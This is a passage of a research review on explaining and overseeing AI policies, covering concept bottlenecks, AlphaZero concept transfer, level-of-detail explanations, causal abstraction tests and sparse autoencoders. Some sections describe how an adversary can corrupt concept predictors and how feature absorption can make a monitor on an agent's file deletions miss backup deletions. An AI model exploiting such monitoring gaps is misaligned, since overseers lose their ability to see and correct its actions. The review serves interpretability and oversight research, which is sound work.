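Good selection cannot make up for too few concepts or inaccurate ones. In the pole task, the score never exceeded 38 out of 100 with two concepts at any accuracy, or 43 with any number of concepts at 85 percent accuracy. Three concepts with 95 percent accuracy scored 77.

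Raman and colleagues also prove that no selection of concepts is safe if an adversary can corrupt the concept predictors. The adversary finds the two states whose action values differ most, then flips every concept that separates them in one of the two states. The states now have identical concept lists, so the policy cannot distinguish them. In a task with 10,000 states, each predictor could still be right in 99.99 percent of them.

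More concepts help against random errors but not against this attack. If the predictions for two states are each right 95 percent of the time, independently, a concept that should separate the states does so with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent. With three such concepts, at least one separates the states 99.9 percent of the time, but an adversary can flip all three.

### The most used concept was not the most important

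Ordering a list of concepts by how often the policy uses each one, though an obvious choice, can work badly, as *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) shows. Pravetz sorted the activations of a network that plays Go on a 7 × 7 board into 64 groups, then trained a policy that receives only the number of the current group. He calls the groups concepts, although they have no names. Assigning a position to a different group changed the chosen move 69.4 percent of the time, so the groups affect what the policy does.

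Pravetz then disabled one group at a time by playing a random legal move whenever that group came up. The full policy won every game, and each test covered 500 games:

| Group | Share of positions | Win rate when disabled | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

Losing C16 hurts the policy about five times as much as losing C47, and C29 matters as much as C47 despite being about a fifth as common. A summary ordered by frequency would start with C47, and readers would probably take it for the core of the policy's strategy. An overseer would be better served by seeing both how common each group is and how much its loss hurts the policy. Measuring that loss for all 64 groups takes 32,000 games, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a real delivery robot.

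The exact losses may differ against other opponents. The opposing Go program was so weak on this small board that a policy making the same choice in every position beat it 97.2 percent of the time. Repeating the grouping from a different random start also put many positions in different groups.

### Teaching concepts to people

If a policy uses concepts that people don't have, people might be able to learn them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

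AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) with those along worse ones (z⁻), and looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. This makes v a candidate for what the preferred plan achieves and the others do not. The sign is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

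They then filtered the candidates for concepts that could be taught, by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checking whether it improved on new examples. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 percent of the rest because those candidates were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

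| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' overall score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is encouraging for overseers, because the grandmasters got better at predicting what a policy would do in new positions.

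But the study cannot show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions for comparison, and it improved less from those. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may just have learned to look for stranger moves, as the researchers acknowledge.

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explains policies to ordinary people in words. Its concepts must be relevant to the goal and apply to many situations, so "king safety" is a concept in chess but "knight on A4" is not. The program matches each action to a prepared explanation, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

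In a test of the explanations, 75 people played Connect 4 and 105 played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with one type of explanation or none, and then played three more. In Connect 4, people who saw concept explanations improved more than those who saw no explanation, only the agent's next move, or the estimated value of each move.

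In Lunar Lander, the full explanations had no such benefit, because the craft acts many times a second and nearly every action has several reasons. Das and colleagues made the explanations coarser by keeping only the concepts that mattered immediately and by combining repeated steps into single instructions, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. People who got explanations with both changes improved significantly more than those who got the full explanations. This supports matching the level of detail to the task, though participants could not change the level themselves.

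The study measured how well people landed the craft themselves, not whether they could predict the agent's actions or spot its mistakes, so their better play doesn't show that the explanations improve oversight. The program also chooses explanations based on the game's states before and after an action, without looking inside the policy. "Because it decreases tilt" may therefore describe a real effect of firing an engine but not the reason the policy fired it.

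### Leaks, labels and missing words

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that a bottleneck may let through more information than its named concepts. Predictors usually give a score rather than a yes or no, and the score can carry other information. For example, the robot's score for "person ahead" might be 0.91 by day and 0.93 at night. The policy could then learn to drive differently at night, although time of day is not one of its listed concepts. An overseer who corrects the score to 1 would also erase that signal, with effects that are hard to predict.

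In their experiments with imperfect predictors, Raman and colleagues pass the raw scores to the policy to preserve information. Two states with the same yes-or-no answers can then lead to different actions, so the division into groups no longer strictly holds.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but lowers accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues instead train the model with a penalty for any information in a score beyond its own concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a similar penalty on image classifiers and found that accuracy rose steadily as a simulated user corrected more concepts. Models with yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections. These results are promising, but a policy, unlike an image classifier, must also handle the later consequences of its actions.

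Labels are a more practical problem, since a predictor usually needs labelled examples of every concept. They are easier to get in games than for a robot in a street, which has no stored record of the objects around it. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects straight from the game's memory, and Das and colleagues used simple rules to label millions of examples.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two ways for developers to save work. They can convert one layer of a trained network into a bottleneck using a small labelled sample, or use a model trained on images and text to generate the concepts. The generated concepts still need checking, because a wrong label gives the overseer a wrong description.

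Using fewer concepts helps too. For a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled features, researchers usually use 112 hand-picked ones. Raman and colleagues' algorithm chose 80 and came within 0.6 percent of the performance achieved with the 112. But it needs examples of all the candidate features before it can choose, so it saves work only after that.

The hardest objection to answer is that a policy may rely on distinctions for which people have no words. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar result for another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent.

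Schut and colleagues teach new concepts through examples, because any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. This worked to some extent for four of the best players in the world, who spent a long time on each puzzle. Most overseers have less expertise and less time.

Restricting the policy to a fixed set of concepts avoids the problem only if the set contains every distinction required for the task. Pravetz tried his 64 groups on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The original network scored 15.1 points per life, but the policy given only the groups scored 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the drop to the groups leaving out how the ball was moving.

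## Who chooses the level of detail

A description built from good concepts can still include too many or too few of them, so someone or something has to choose how much detail an overseer sees. A designer can set the level to suit the overseer's job, the overseer can adjust it, or a program can infer it from the overseer's question.

### A level for each job

Suppose a robot arm fails to pick up a cup. Han and Norton (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, suggest telling an expert operator that the robot found no valid inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that would put the hand where it needs to be. A bystander, who could do little with that detail, would hear only that the robot could not reach the object.

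Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose three levels for agents that people program in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions:

| Level | Intended reader | What the explanation is about |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | Events in the code, such as a message arriving or an action failing |
| Design | Designer | The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions |
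| Domain | End user | The requirements of the job, in the language of the field |

Their program logs events in the code, translates them into events at the design level, and presents them as a story. A reader can pick any event and ask for its cause. At the design level, for instance, the program traces an action to an intention, and the intention to a goal. A reader's role is only a guide to where to start, because readers may request any level.

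The prototype covers the implementation and design levels but not the domain level, which is probably the one most overseers would need. It also relies on programmers having written the goals into the code. Yan and colleagues think the framework could extend to language models and other learned agents, but someone would have to show that the goals in the explanation match what the network computes.

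Roles are useful only if people in the same role need similar detail. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption, that people's knowledge of an app predicts how much detail they prefer. In a survey, 58 people took a short quiz on office software and another on web browsers, then chose among five levels of detail for explanations of such software. Quiz scores had almost no correlation with the preferred level (−0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers). The middle level was the most popular for both.

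This is weak evidence against roles. With 53 answers about office software, the margin of error on the correlation is nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the survey could have missed a modest link. At least half of the participants got the top grade on the browser quiz, which left little variation in knowledge to compare. They also stated preferences about familiar programs, without having to use the explanations for anything.

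People may want more detail about an unfamiliar agent. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants compared example explanations of a learned agent's behaviour and preferred those that gave ample information and covered the agent's whole strategy. But people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them judge the agent.

*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) replaces job titles with user types learned from data. In its example, a rescue robot has five types of supervisor, each with different false beliefs. One type thinks that refuelling is a waste of time and that puddles can break the robot. The program first asks people which of the robot's steps would make sense to them after various messages, then groups those who need similar messages. It infers a new person's type from the steps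 they find puzzling rather than asking them, because people may not know what the types are.

### Detail on request

When users choose the level of detail, designers don't have to guess what they need. Interface designers often use progressive disclosure, where a screen shows the main points first and reveals the rest when the user asks. Overview-plus-detail displays show both levels at once, as when a close-up map includes a small inset of the whole area. Fanoos gives users a similar choice by letting them ask for a "more abstract" or "less abstract" answer.

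*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 457 papers on interactive systems that use abstraction. Many designers follow the decades-old rule "Overview First, Zoom and Filter, Details on Demand". For a delivery robot, the overview might list the day's trips. Clicking on a trip would show its stops, and clicking on a stop would show the sensor readings. Other researchers recommend that experts who already know the overall picture start with the details. An engineer investigating a collision, for example, may want to begin at the moment of impact.

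Most of the systems in the review offer one fixed abstraction. Some let users switch between several, and a few let them build their own, for instance by choosing which attributes appear in an overview. That last option could be valuable to an overseer who suspects a battery problem, because adding a battery column to the list of trips would help more than doubling the number of nodes in a policy graph.

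The finer level also has to be available when someone asks for it. Han and Norton cite a research robot that typically produces 0.1 gigabytes of data a minute, or 144 gigabytes a day. A system that records everything soon runs out of space and starts overwriting old data, possibly including data an investigator will want. Han and Norton recommend storing explanations at several levels and linking those that come from the same data, so that people can move between them.

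The main weakness of user control is that people may not know what detail they are missing. Min and colleagues point out that a system's level of abstraction can be too low or too high for the user's needs. A level that is too high is harder to notice, as with the one-sentence description of the Mountain Car policy. Their review leaves out empirical studies, so it doesn't show how often people open the finer level when they need it.

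Obaidi and colleagues describe an experiment with 162 people in which those who saw misleading explanations trusted a system more, and followed its output more closely, than those who saw only its predictions.

### Working out the level from a question

A person's question can reveal a gap in their knowledge that they are unaware of. Someone who asks a robot "Why don't you go straight there?" has described a plan they think would work, called a foil. If it wouldn't work, they are missing at least one fact that rules it out. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati use foils to choose the level of detail in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), and develop the method further in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021).

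The method starts from the robot's planning model, which lists facts that can be true or false. For each action, the model also lists the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts the action changes. Deleting a fact from the whole model gives a simpler one. Every plan that works in the full model still works in the simpler one, but some plans that would fail in reality may also work there because they no longer have to meet the deleted precondition.

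These models form a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and one fact fewer at each step up. If a person might be unaware of any combination of five facts, the lattice has 2⁵, or 32, models. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the person's understanding matches one of them, but the program isn't told which one.

In the example, a Mars rover has to sample a rock at waypoint 1. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 percent, and the battery is below that. The rover therefore plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to waypoint 1 and take the sample. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to waypoint 1. The operator may not know about the three battery thresholds (25, 50 and 75 percent), whether the rover's storage is full, or whether its solar panels are active.

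1. **Find the models the operator might hold.** The program keeps those in which the operator's plan works. This excludes every model that contains the 75 percent threshold.
2. **Keep only the simplest of these.** In the example there are two. Adding facts never makes a failed plan work again, so an explanation that defeats the operator's plan in the simplest models also defeats it in the more detailed ones. The program therefore doesn't need to find out which model the operator holds.
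3. **Test each missing fact.** The program adds it to the models and checks whether the plan still works.
4. **Choose the cheapest set of facts that defeats the plan.** Here the 75 percent threshold is enough.

| Step in the operator's plan | Without the 75 percent threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to waypoint 1 | Possible | Possible |
| Sample the rock | Possible | Impossible, because the battery is too low |

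The explanation includes the facts that sampling needs more than 75 percent charge and that the rover can recharge at the lander. It leaves out the other four.

An engineer who knows about the threshold might instead suggest driving to waypoint 1, charging there from the solar cells and then sampling. The program's explanation is that charging this way requires active solar panels, and the rover's are not active. The operator and the engineer get different explanations without having to state their jobs. A person who suggested both plans would need both facts.

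The method resembles the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues, with the person's plan serving as the spurious counterexample. Unlike a verification program, however, the method has no direct access to the abstraction that produced the counterexample, because that abstraction is in the person's mind.

In a demonstration with a real robot, the vocabulary also differed between levels. The robot was putting away groceries and needed a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. Someone who asked why the robot didn't do this itself was told that the shelf was out of reach. An expert who suggested a particular grip was told that gripping the jar near the bottom would make the arm hit the table.

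### Cost, speed and a test with students

Finding the lowest-cost explanation is NP-hard when there are several foils. A faster, greedy method repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil defeated. Sreedharan and colleagues say the resulting explanation's cost is at most ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact can defeat. That cannot be right for k = 1, because ln 1 is 0. The standard bound for this kind of method is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) times the minimum, or 1.5 times when k is 2.

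They tested the method on five standard planning tasks, each with 30 problems. The table shows the average results with four foils per problem. An update is one change to the person's model, such as adding a precondition to an action. One kind of fact can cover many individual facts.

| Task | Updates to explain everything | Updates in the cheapest explanation | Kinds of fact in it | Time, exact method | Time, greedy method |
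|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 91 | 17 | 1.8 | 25 s | 10 s |
| Rover | 193 | 11 | 2.0 | 204 s | 49 s |
| Satellite | 63 | 43 | 2.3 | 19 s | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 154 | 29 | 1.7 | 25 s | 12 s |
| Sokoban | 221 | 136 | 2.2 | 9 s | 5 s |

The greedy explanations needed only 1 to 7 percent more updates than the fewest possible. But an explanation that uses few kinds of fact can still be long. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, about two kinds of fact required 136 updates because they appear in so many actions. A program generated the foils by planning in randomly chosen simpler models, and real people may ask about other things.

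The method can also handle a foil that would work but cost more than the robot's plan, by explaining enough facts about costs to show the difference. If the person holds false beliefs and also lacks some facts, the explanation can still refute the foil, but it may be much longer because it has to describe every use of the relevant facts, including uses the person already understands.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested simpler explanations on 28 students, who played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they tried an impossible move, half the students saw the full model and the rest saw a simpler one. The group with simpler explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, against 200.9 for the others, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1). The paper gives no test of statistical significance, and with 14 students per group the difference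 could be due to chance.

The program also chose the students' level of detail without the lattice search, by picking one of the failed preconditions and building a simpler model around it. The study therefore tests whether less detail helps people play the game, and cannot show that the search finds the right amount.

### Policies without a written model

The lattice needs a symbolic model of the task that lists every fact, precondition and effect. Learned policies rarely come with one. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) use a simulator and concepts supplied by users to build only the part of the model needed to answer the question.

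In their example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull, and a user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The simulator shows that walking left fails. To find the reason, the program lists every concept absent at that moment, including "no skull on the left". It then samples nearby states in which walking left works and removes any concept that is absent in at least one of them, since that concept cannot be a precondition. "No skull on the left" survives and becomes the explanation.

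If the program rules out every concept, it reports that its vocabulary is insufficient. This is useful to an overseer, who would otherwise get a plausible explanation in the wrong terms. The full version allows for mistakes in recognising concepts and attaches a probability to each explanation. In one case, it gave the correct explanation a probability of only 51 percent.

The researchers also compared these explanations with heat maps in the Sokoban game with a switch. The 23 students who saw concept explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who saw heat maps took 134, a statistically significant difference. Every heat map highlighted the switch, but this evidently helped students less than an explanation of what was wrong.

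Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, change the environment and retrain the agent until it does what the observer expected. Suppose a taxi drives away from its passenger. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still drives away. When the program removes the need for fuel, the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that the taxi was going to refuel.

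This works without knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes, but it requires known states and actions and a list of changes that are meaningful to the observer. Each attempt also requires more training, which could take a great deal of compute for a large network. The result explains why training in this environment leads to the behaviour, but it may not describe how the finished network produces it.

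Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, consider people who could not follow the full model even if they had it. Their program simplifies the model as far as it can while keeping the answer to the person's question true. For example, if a robot chef cannot bake a cake because it has no whisk to make the batter, the program can leave out the movements of the arm and the chance of dropping something. The simplified model still shows why the cake is impossible. However, the method again starts from a symbolic model, which people must write or a program must learn.

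### Questions nobody asks

A computed explanation answers only the question someone asks. The rover's operator will learn about the solar panels only by suggesting a plan that uses them. Someone who asks why the car in Mountain Car doesn't accelerate right all the way will learn that the engine is too weak, but not that the policy brakes at the top of the left slope. An overseer who expects the right action for the wrong reason has no alternative action, or foil, to ask about.

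Most of these methods also assume that the agent has good reasons for its choice. *Bridging the Gap* explains why the user's plan fails or costs more than the agent's. If the plan does neither, the paper suggests that the agent could adopt it. The method is therefore a poor fit for a car that brakes needlessly at shadows, because nothing about the road makes it worse to keep driving. Finkelstein and colleagues' method might identify the shadows as the cause, but only if someone had included removing them in the list of changes to try.

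The three ways of choosing a level work better together. An overseer's role can determine what the first screen shows, their questions can determine which facts to add, and they can ask for more detail at any time. But overseers won't know to ask about dangers they don't suspect, so the first screen should also show the most serious known exceptions to the coarse description.

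## Broad and narrow descriptions of a network's internals

Researchers have to describe the computation inside a network to find out how it produces an agent's behaviour, and these descriptions also range from coarse to fine. A language model counts as a policy here because it selects the next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. The coarsest description of it gives only the input text and the output token, while the finest lists every multiplication.

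### Swapping parts between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network at a high level. Researchers propose an algorithm and identify the part of the network that should hold each intermediate result. They then change an intermediate result in the algorithm, make the same change in the corresponding part of the network, and compare the outputs.

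Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes a + b and then adds c.

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). The partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the other run. The answer is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying the activations that supposedly hold a + b from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run. If the network answers 12, it passes the test.

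Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. One success proves little. A network that adds b and c first would also give 12 if someone swapped in its partial sum, because 1 + 11 = 12. With (4, 5, 8) as the second input, the two algorithms predict different answers, 12 and 14. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer ÷ all swaps

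This resembles the share of matching actions, but it compares answers after a change inside the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching answers still don't show where the network holds each intermediate result. Showing this requires a separate part of the network for each variable in the algorithm.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran such tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. A partial sum may be spread over many neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, a method that rotates the space of activations and learns which directions to swap.

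Up to the fourth of the model's 12 layers, the three numbers were separate. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. In between, no account in which the model first computes a partial sum fitted perfectly, though adding a and b first fitted better than the other orders. The researchers think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use a when it processes b but cannot yet use c.

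### Covering more inputs or being right more often

The account that the network holds the complete answer did pass every test at every layer. It is perfectly accurate but reveals nothing about the steps that produce the answer. At the opposite extreme, a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that perform a task, is always a faithful account of itself but not a useful one, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

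Between these extremes, an account may be right for some inputs only. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different accounts cover different inputs. In their illustration, a network might add a and b first when a is at most 3, add b and c first when a is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when a is larger. Inputs that no account explains well enough get the empty account. The strength of the combined account is its coverage:

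coverage = inputs with a non-empty account ÷ all inputs

To divide up the inputs, a program tests every pair of them under each account. For each account, it ranks the inputs by how well their swaps worked and adds them to a group one at a time until the next would push the accuracy below a limit the user sets. The program assigns the largest group to its account, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

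The gains from combining accounts were clearest when GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)", a task with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required 100 percent accuracy, no single account covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. When they required only 80 percent, every account, single or combined, covered all the inputs. An overseer who is told that an account covers all inputs therefore also needs to know how much accuracy was required.

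The figures for the combinations somewhat overstate how well they work, because the program selects inputs using the same swaps that it then scores, and it scores only swaps between inputs that share an account. The program also returns a list of inputs rather than a condition such as "a is at most 3". A person can read a list of 64 inputs, but for ordinary text the list would be endless, and someone would have to find a rule to describe it.

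### How many swaps are enough

An accuracy of 95 percent could come from 20 swaps or 20,000. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees to such tests. For a number of swaps fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the sample needed to estimate the accuracy to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off:

number of swaps ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

At 95 percent confidence, an estimate to within five percentage points takes 738 swaps, and one to within a single point takes 18,445.

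Researchers often watch results come in and stop when they look good, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee instead computes a range that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops. One version of the range narrows faster when the results vary little. It needed 64 tests to establish that a simplified digit-recognition network was at least 90 percent faithful to the original, compared with 1,141 for a more basic version. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average.

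A guarantee of this kind applies only to the chosen type of swap. Asiaee simplified the digit network by keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, choosing those whose activity varied most. Each test then copied a random selection of the kept neurons' values from another image:

| Neurons kept | Fidelity when each neuron has a 10% chance of a swap | Fidelity when each has a 50% chance |
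|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| 128 | 91.7% | 49.3% |
| 256 | 99.0% | 68.9% |

The same simplified network can be 99 or 69 percent faithful, depending on how severe the test is. Asiaee recommends reporting faithfulness at several severities. The method can establish that the measured score is reliable, but not that the account describes the real mechanism.

### Whether any algorithm can be made to fit

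A swap requires first matching the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, and a program usually learns this matching. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the matching can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs still produce different activations. A flexible enough matching can then identify the input from the activations and supply whatever activations lead to the required answer. In that case, the matching contains most of the algorithm, so the test reveals little about the network.

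They also showed this in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to name that person. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names. With a flexible matching between the algorithm and the network, accuracy reached 100 percent even for untrained models with random weights. When the researchers restricted the matching to rotations, accuracy came close to 100 percent only after training.

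Researchers usually respond by restricting the matching. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear matching could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

They also point out that their proof shows only that a perfect matching exists, not that a program can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but it helps less with their experiments, which measured accuracy on examples held back from training.

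*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result to an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation. Others expected stricter rules to block the argument, such as requiring that the match also hold when something changes. Swap tests impose such a requirement, but this isn't enough to block the argument when the matching is flexible.

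Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a related problem in causal models generally. If someone predicts the effect of changing B alone, and accepts an experiment as "changing B alone" only when the result agrees with the prediction, then no experiment can prove the model wrong. A learned matching carries a similar risk when the only evidence for it is that the swaps work.

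*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two-digit addition to show that even linear matching can produce false accounts. The sum 27 + 64 requires carrying a one, while 18 + 11 does not. If a language model represents the carry, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that produced this effect well. But when they removed those directions, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent normally, so it hardly seems to use them for addition.

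Their explanation is that the matching joined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and one that can raise or lower the answer by ten. The swap connects these directions even if the network does not. In another model, the same method made it look as if a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, which is not a rule of English.

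The matching in these experiments was slightly more flexible than a rotation, and rotations alone had failed to locate the carry. The paper proves that rotations can also go wrong, though under stricter conditions. It also notes that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that a swap may legitimately use directions that normally have no effect on the output. That answer is weaker when the two directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and number.

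A successful swap shows only that the directions can control the answer, so removing the supposed mechanism is a useful second test. Removal isn't conclusive either, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Features without a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction works only if someone can guess the algorithm. Sparse autoencoders need no guess and, unlike the probes that found chess concepts in AlphaZero, no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few features active at a time. For activations x, it computes

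f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the attempt to reconstruct x. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The penalty grows with the number of active features or with their strength. People then read texts that activate a feature and give it a name.

The number of features in a dictionary affects how specific each one is. In a larger dictionary, a feature for punctuation marks may undergo feature splitting, where it breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. An overseer who wants the broader description then has to assemble it from the narrower features.

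Absorption is harder to notice. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as a female-name part plus a part specific to Lily. If each active feature adds λ to the penalty, using a general and a specific feature adds 2λ. A single Lily feature that includes both parts reconstructs the activations equally well and adds only λ, so training tends to switch off the general feature for that name.

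The label "female names" is now false, since the feature means "female names except Lily". A coarse description normally loses distinctions but still applies to every member of the group. After absorption, it no longer applies to members that have their own finer description.

Suppose an overseer sets an alarm on a feature labelled "deleting files" in a language-model agent. If a feature for deleting backups has absorbed those cases, the alarm does not go off when the agent deletes a backup.

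Sparse autoencoder features may also be of limited use for testing a specific account. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks' internals, found that they were no better than single neurons for locating an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, which looks for variables specified in advance, did best. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

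### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, learn coarse and fine features together. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the idea and extend it. Training reconstructs the activations several times, using only the first m features each time, and adds up the errors:

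loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α × auxiliary loss

The sum runs over several sizes m, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The auxiliary loss helps to prevent features that never activate.

The first 100 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, which favors general features. Suppose they include the female-name feature but not the Lily feature. If the female-name feature did not activate on "Lily", the reconstruction from these 100 features would lack the information that the name is female, and its error would rise. The nested loss therefore penalizes solutions in which the Lily feature absorbs the general one.

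Martin-Linares and Ling summarise benchmark results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, in which Matryoshka versions substantially reduced splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations about as well as competing designs. The Matryoshka versions take more computation to train because they reconstruct the activations repeatedly. They probably also lose some accuracy when the number of active features is fixed, because "Lily" now takes up two places instead of one, leaving fewer for the rest of the text.

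Reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of label quality. Cao and colleagues compared four designs, and the one that reconstructed activations best did worse on splitting and absorption than an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

That design, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), still suits adjustable descriptions in that it adds features one at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. Each step lowers the reconstruction error, and a user can stop after any number of steps without retraining. However, the earliest features account for the most activity and don't necessarily have the broadest meaning.

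Matryoshka features can also change from one training run to the next, so a description may not carry over to a new dictionary. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. After each round, they considered only the features in the smallest reconstruction and kept the fewest that accounted for 90 percent of the estimated influence on the model's next token. The last two rounds had 197 features in common.

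A person could read a list of 197 features in an afternoon. Their persistence across rounds doesn't show that separate runs would find the same 197, because each round started with the features chosen in the previous one already in place.

### Trees of features

A nested dictionary puts general features before specific ones but doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one. Researchers have usually inferred this from activations, treating feature A as the parent of feature B if A is nearly always active when B is.

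Cao and colleagues show that this rule is unreliable. One feature in their study had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20 percent of tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated features. Another fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its supposed children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature happened to be weakly active.

They instead build the tree into the autoencoder. Each feature below the top level has a parent and can be active only if the parent is. The nested loss encourages the parent and child to represent related things, and during training the program moves unused children to parents that need them. To check a pair, they estimate the direction that best detects the child's concept and see whether both features point along it.

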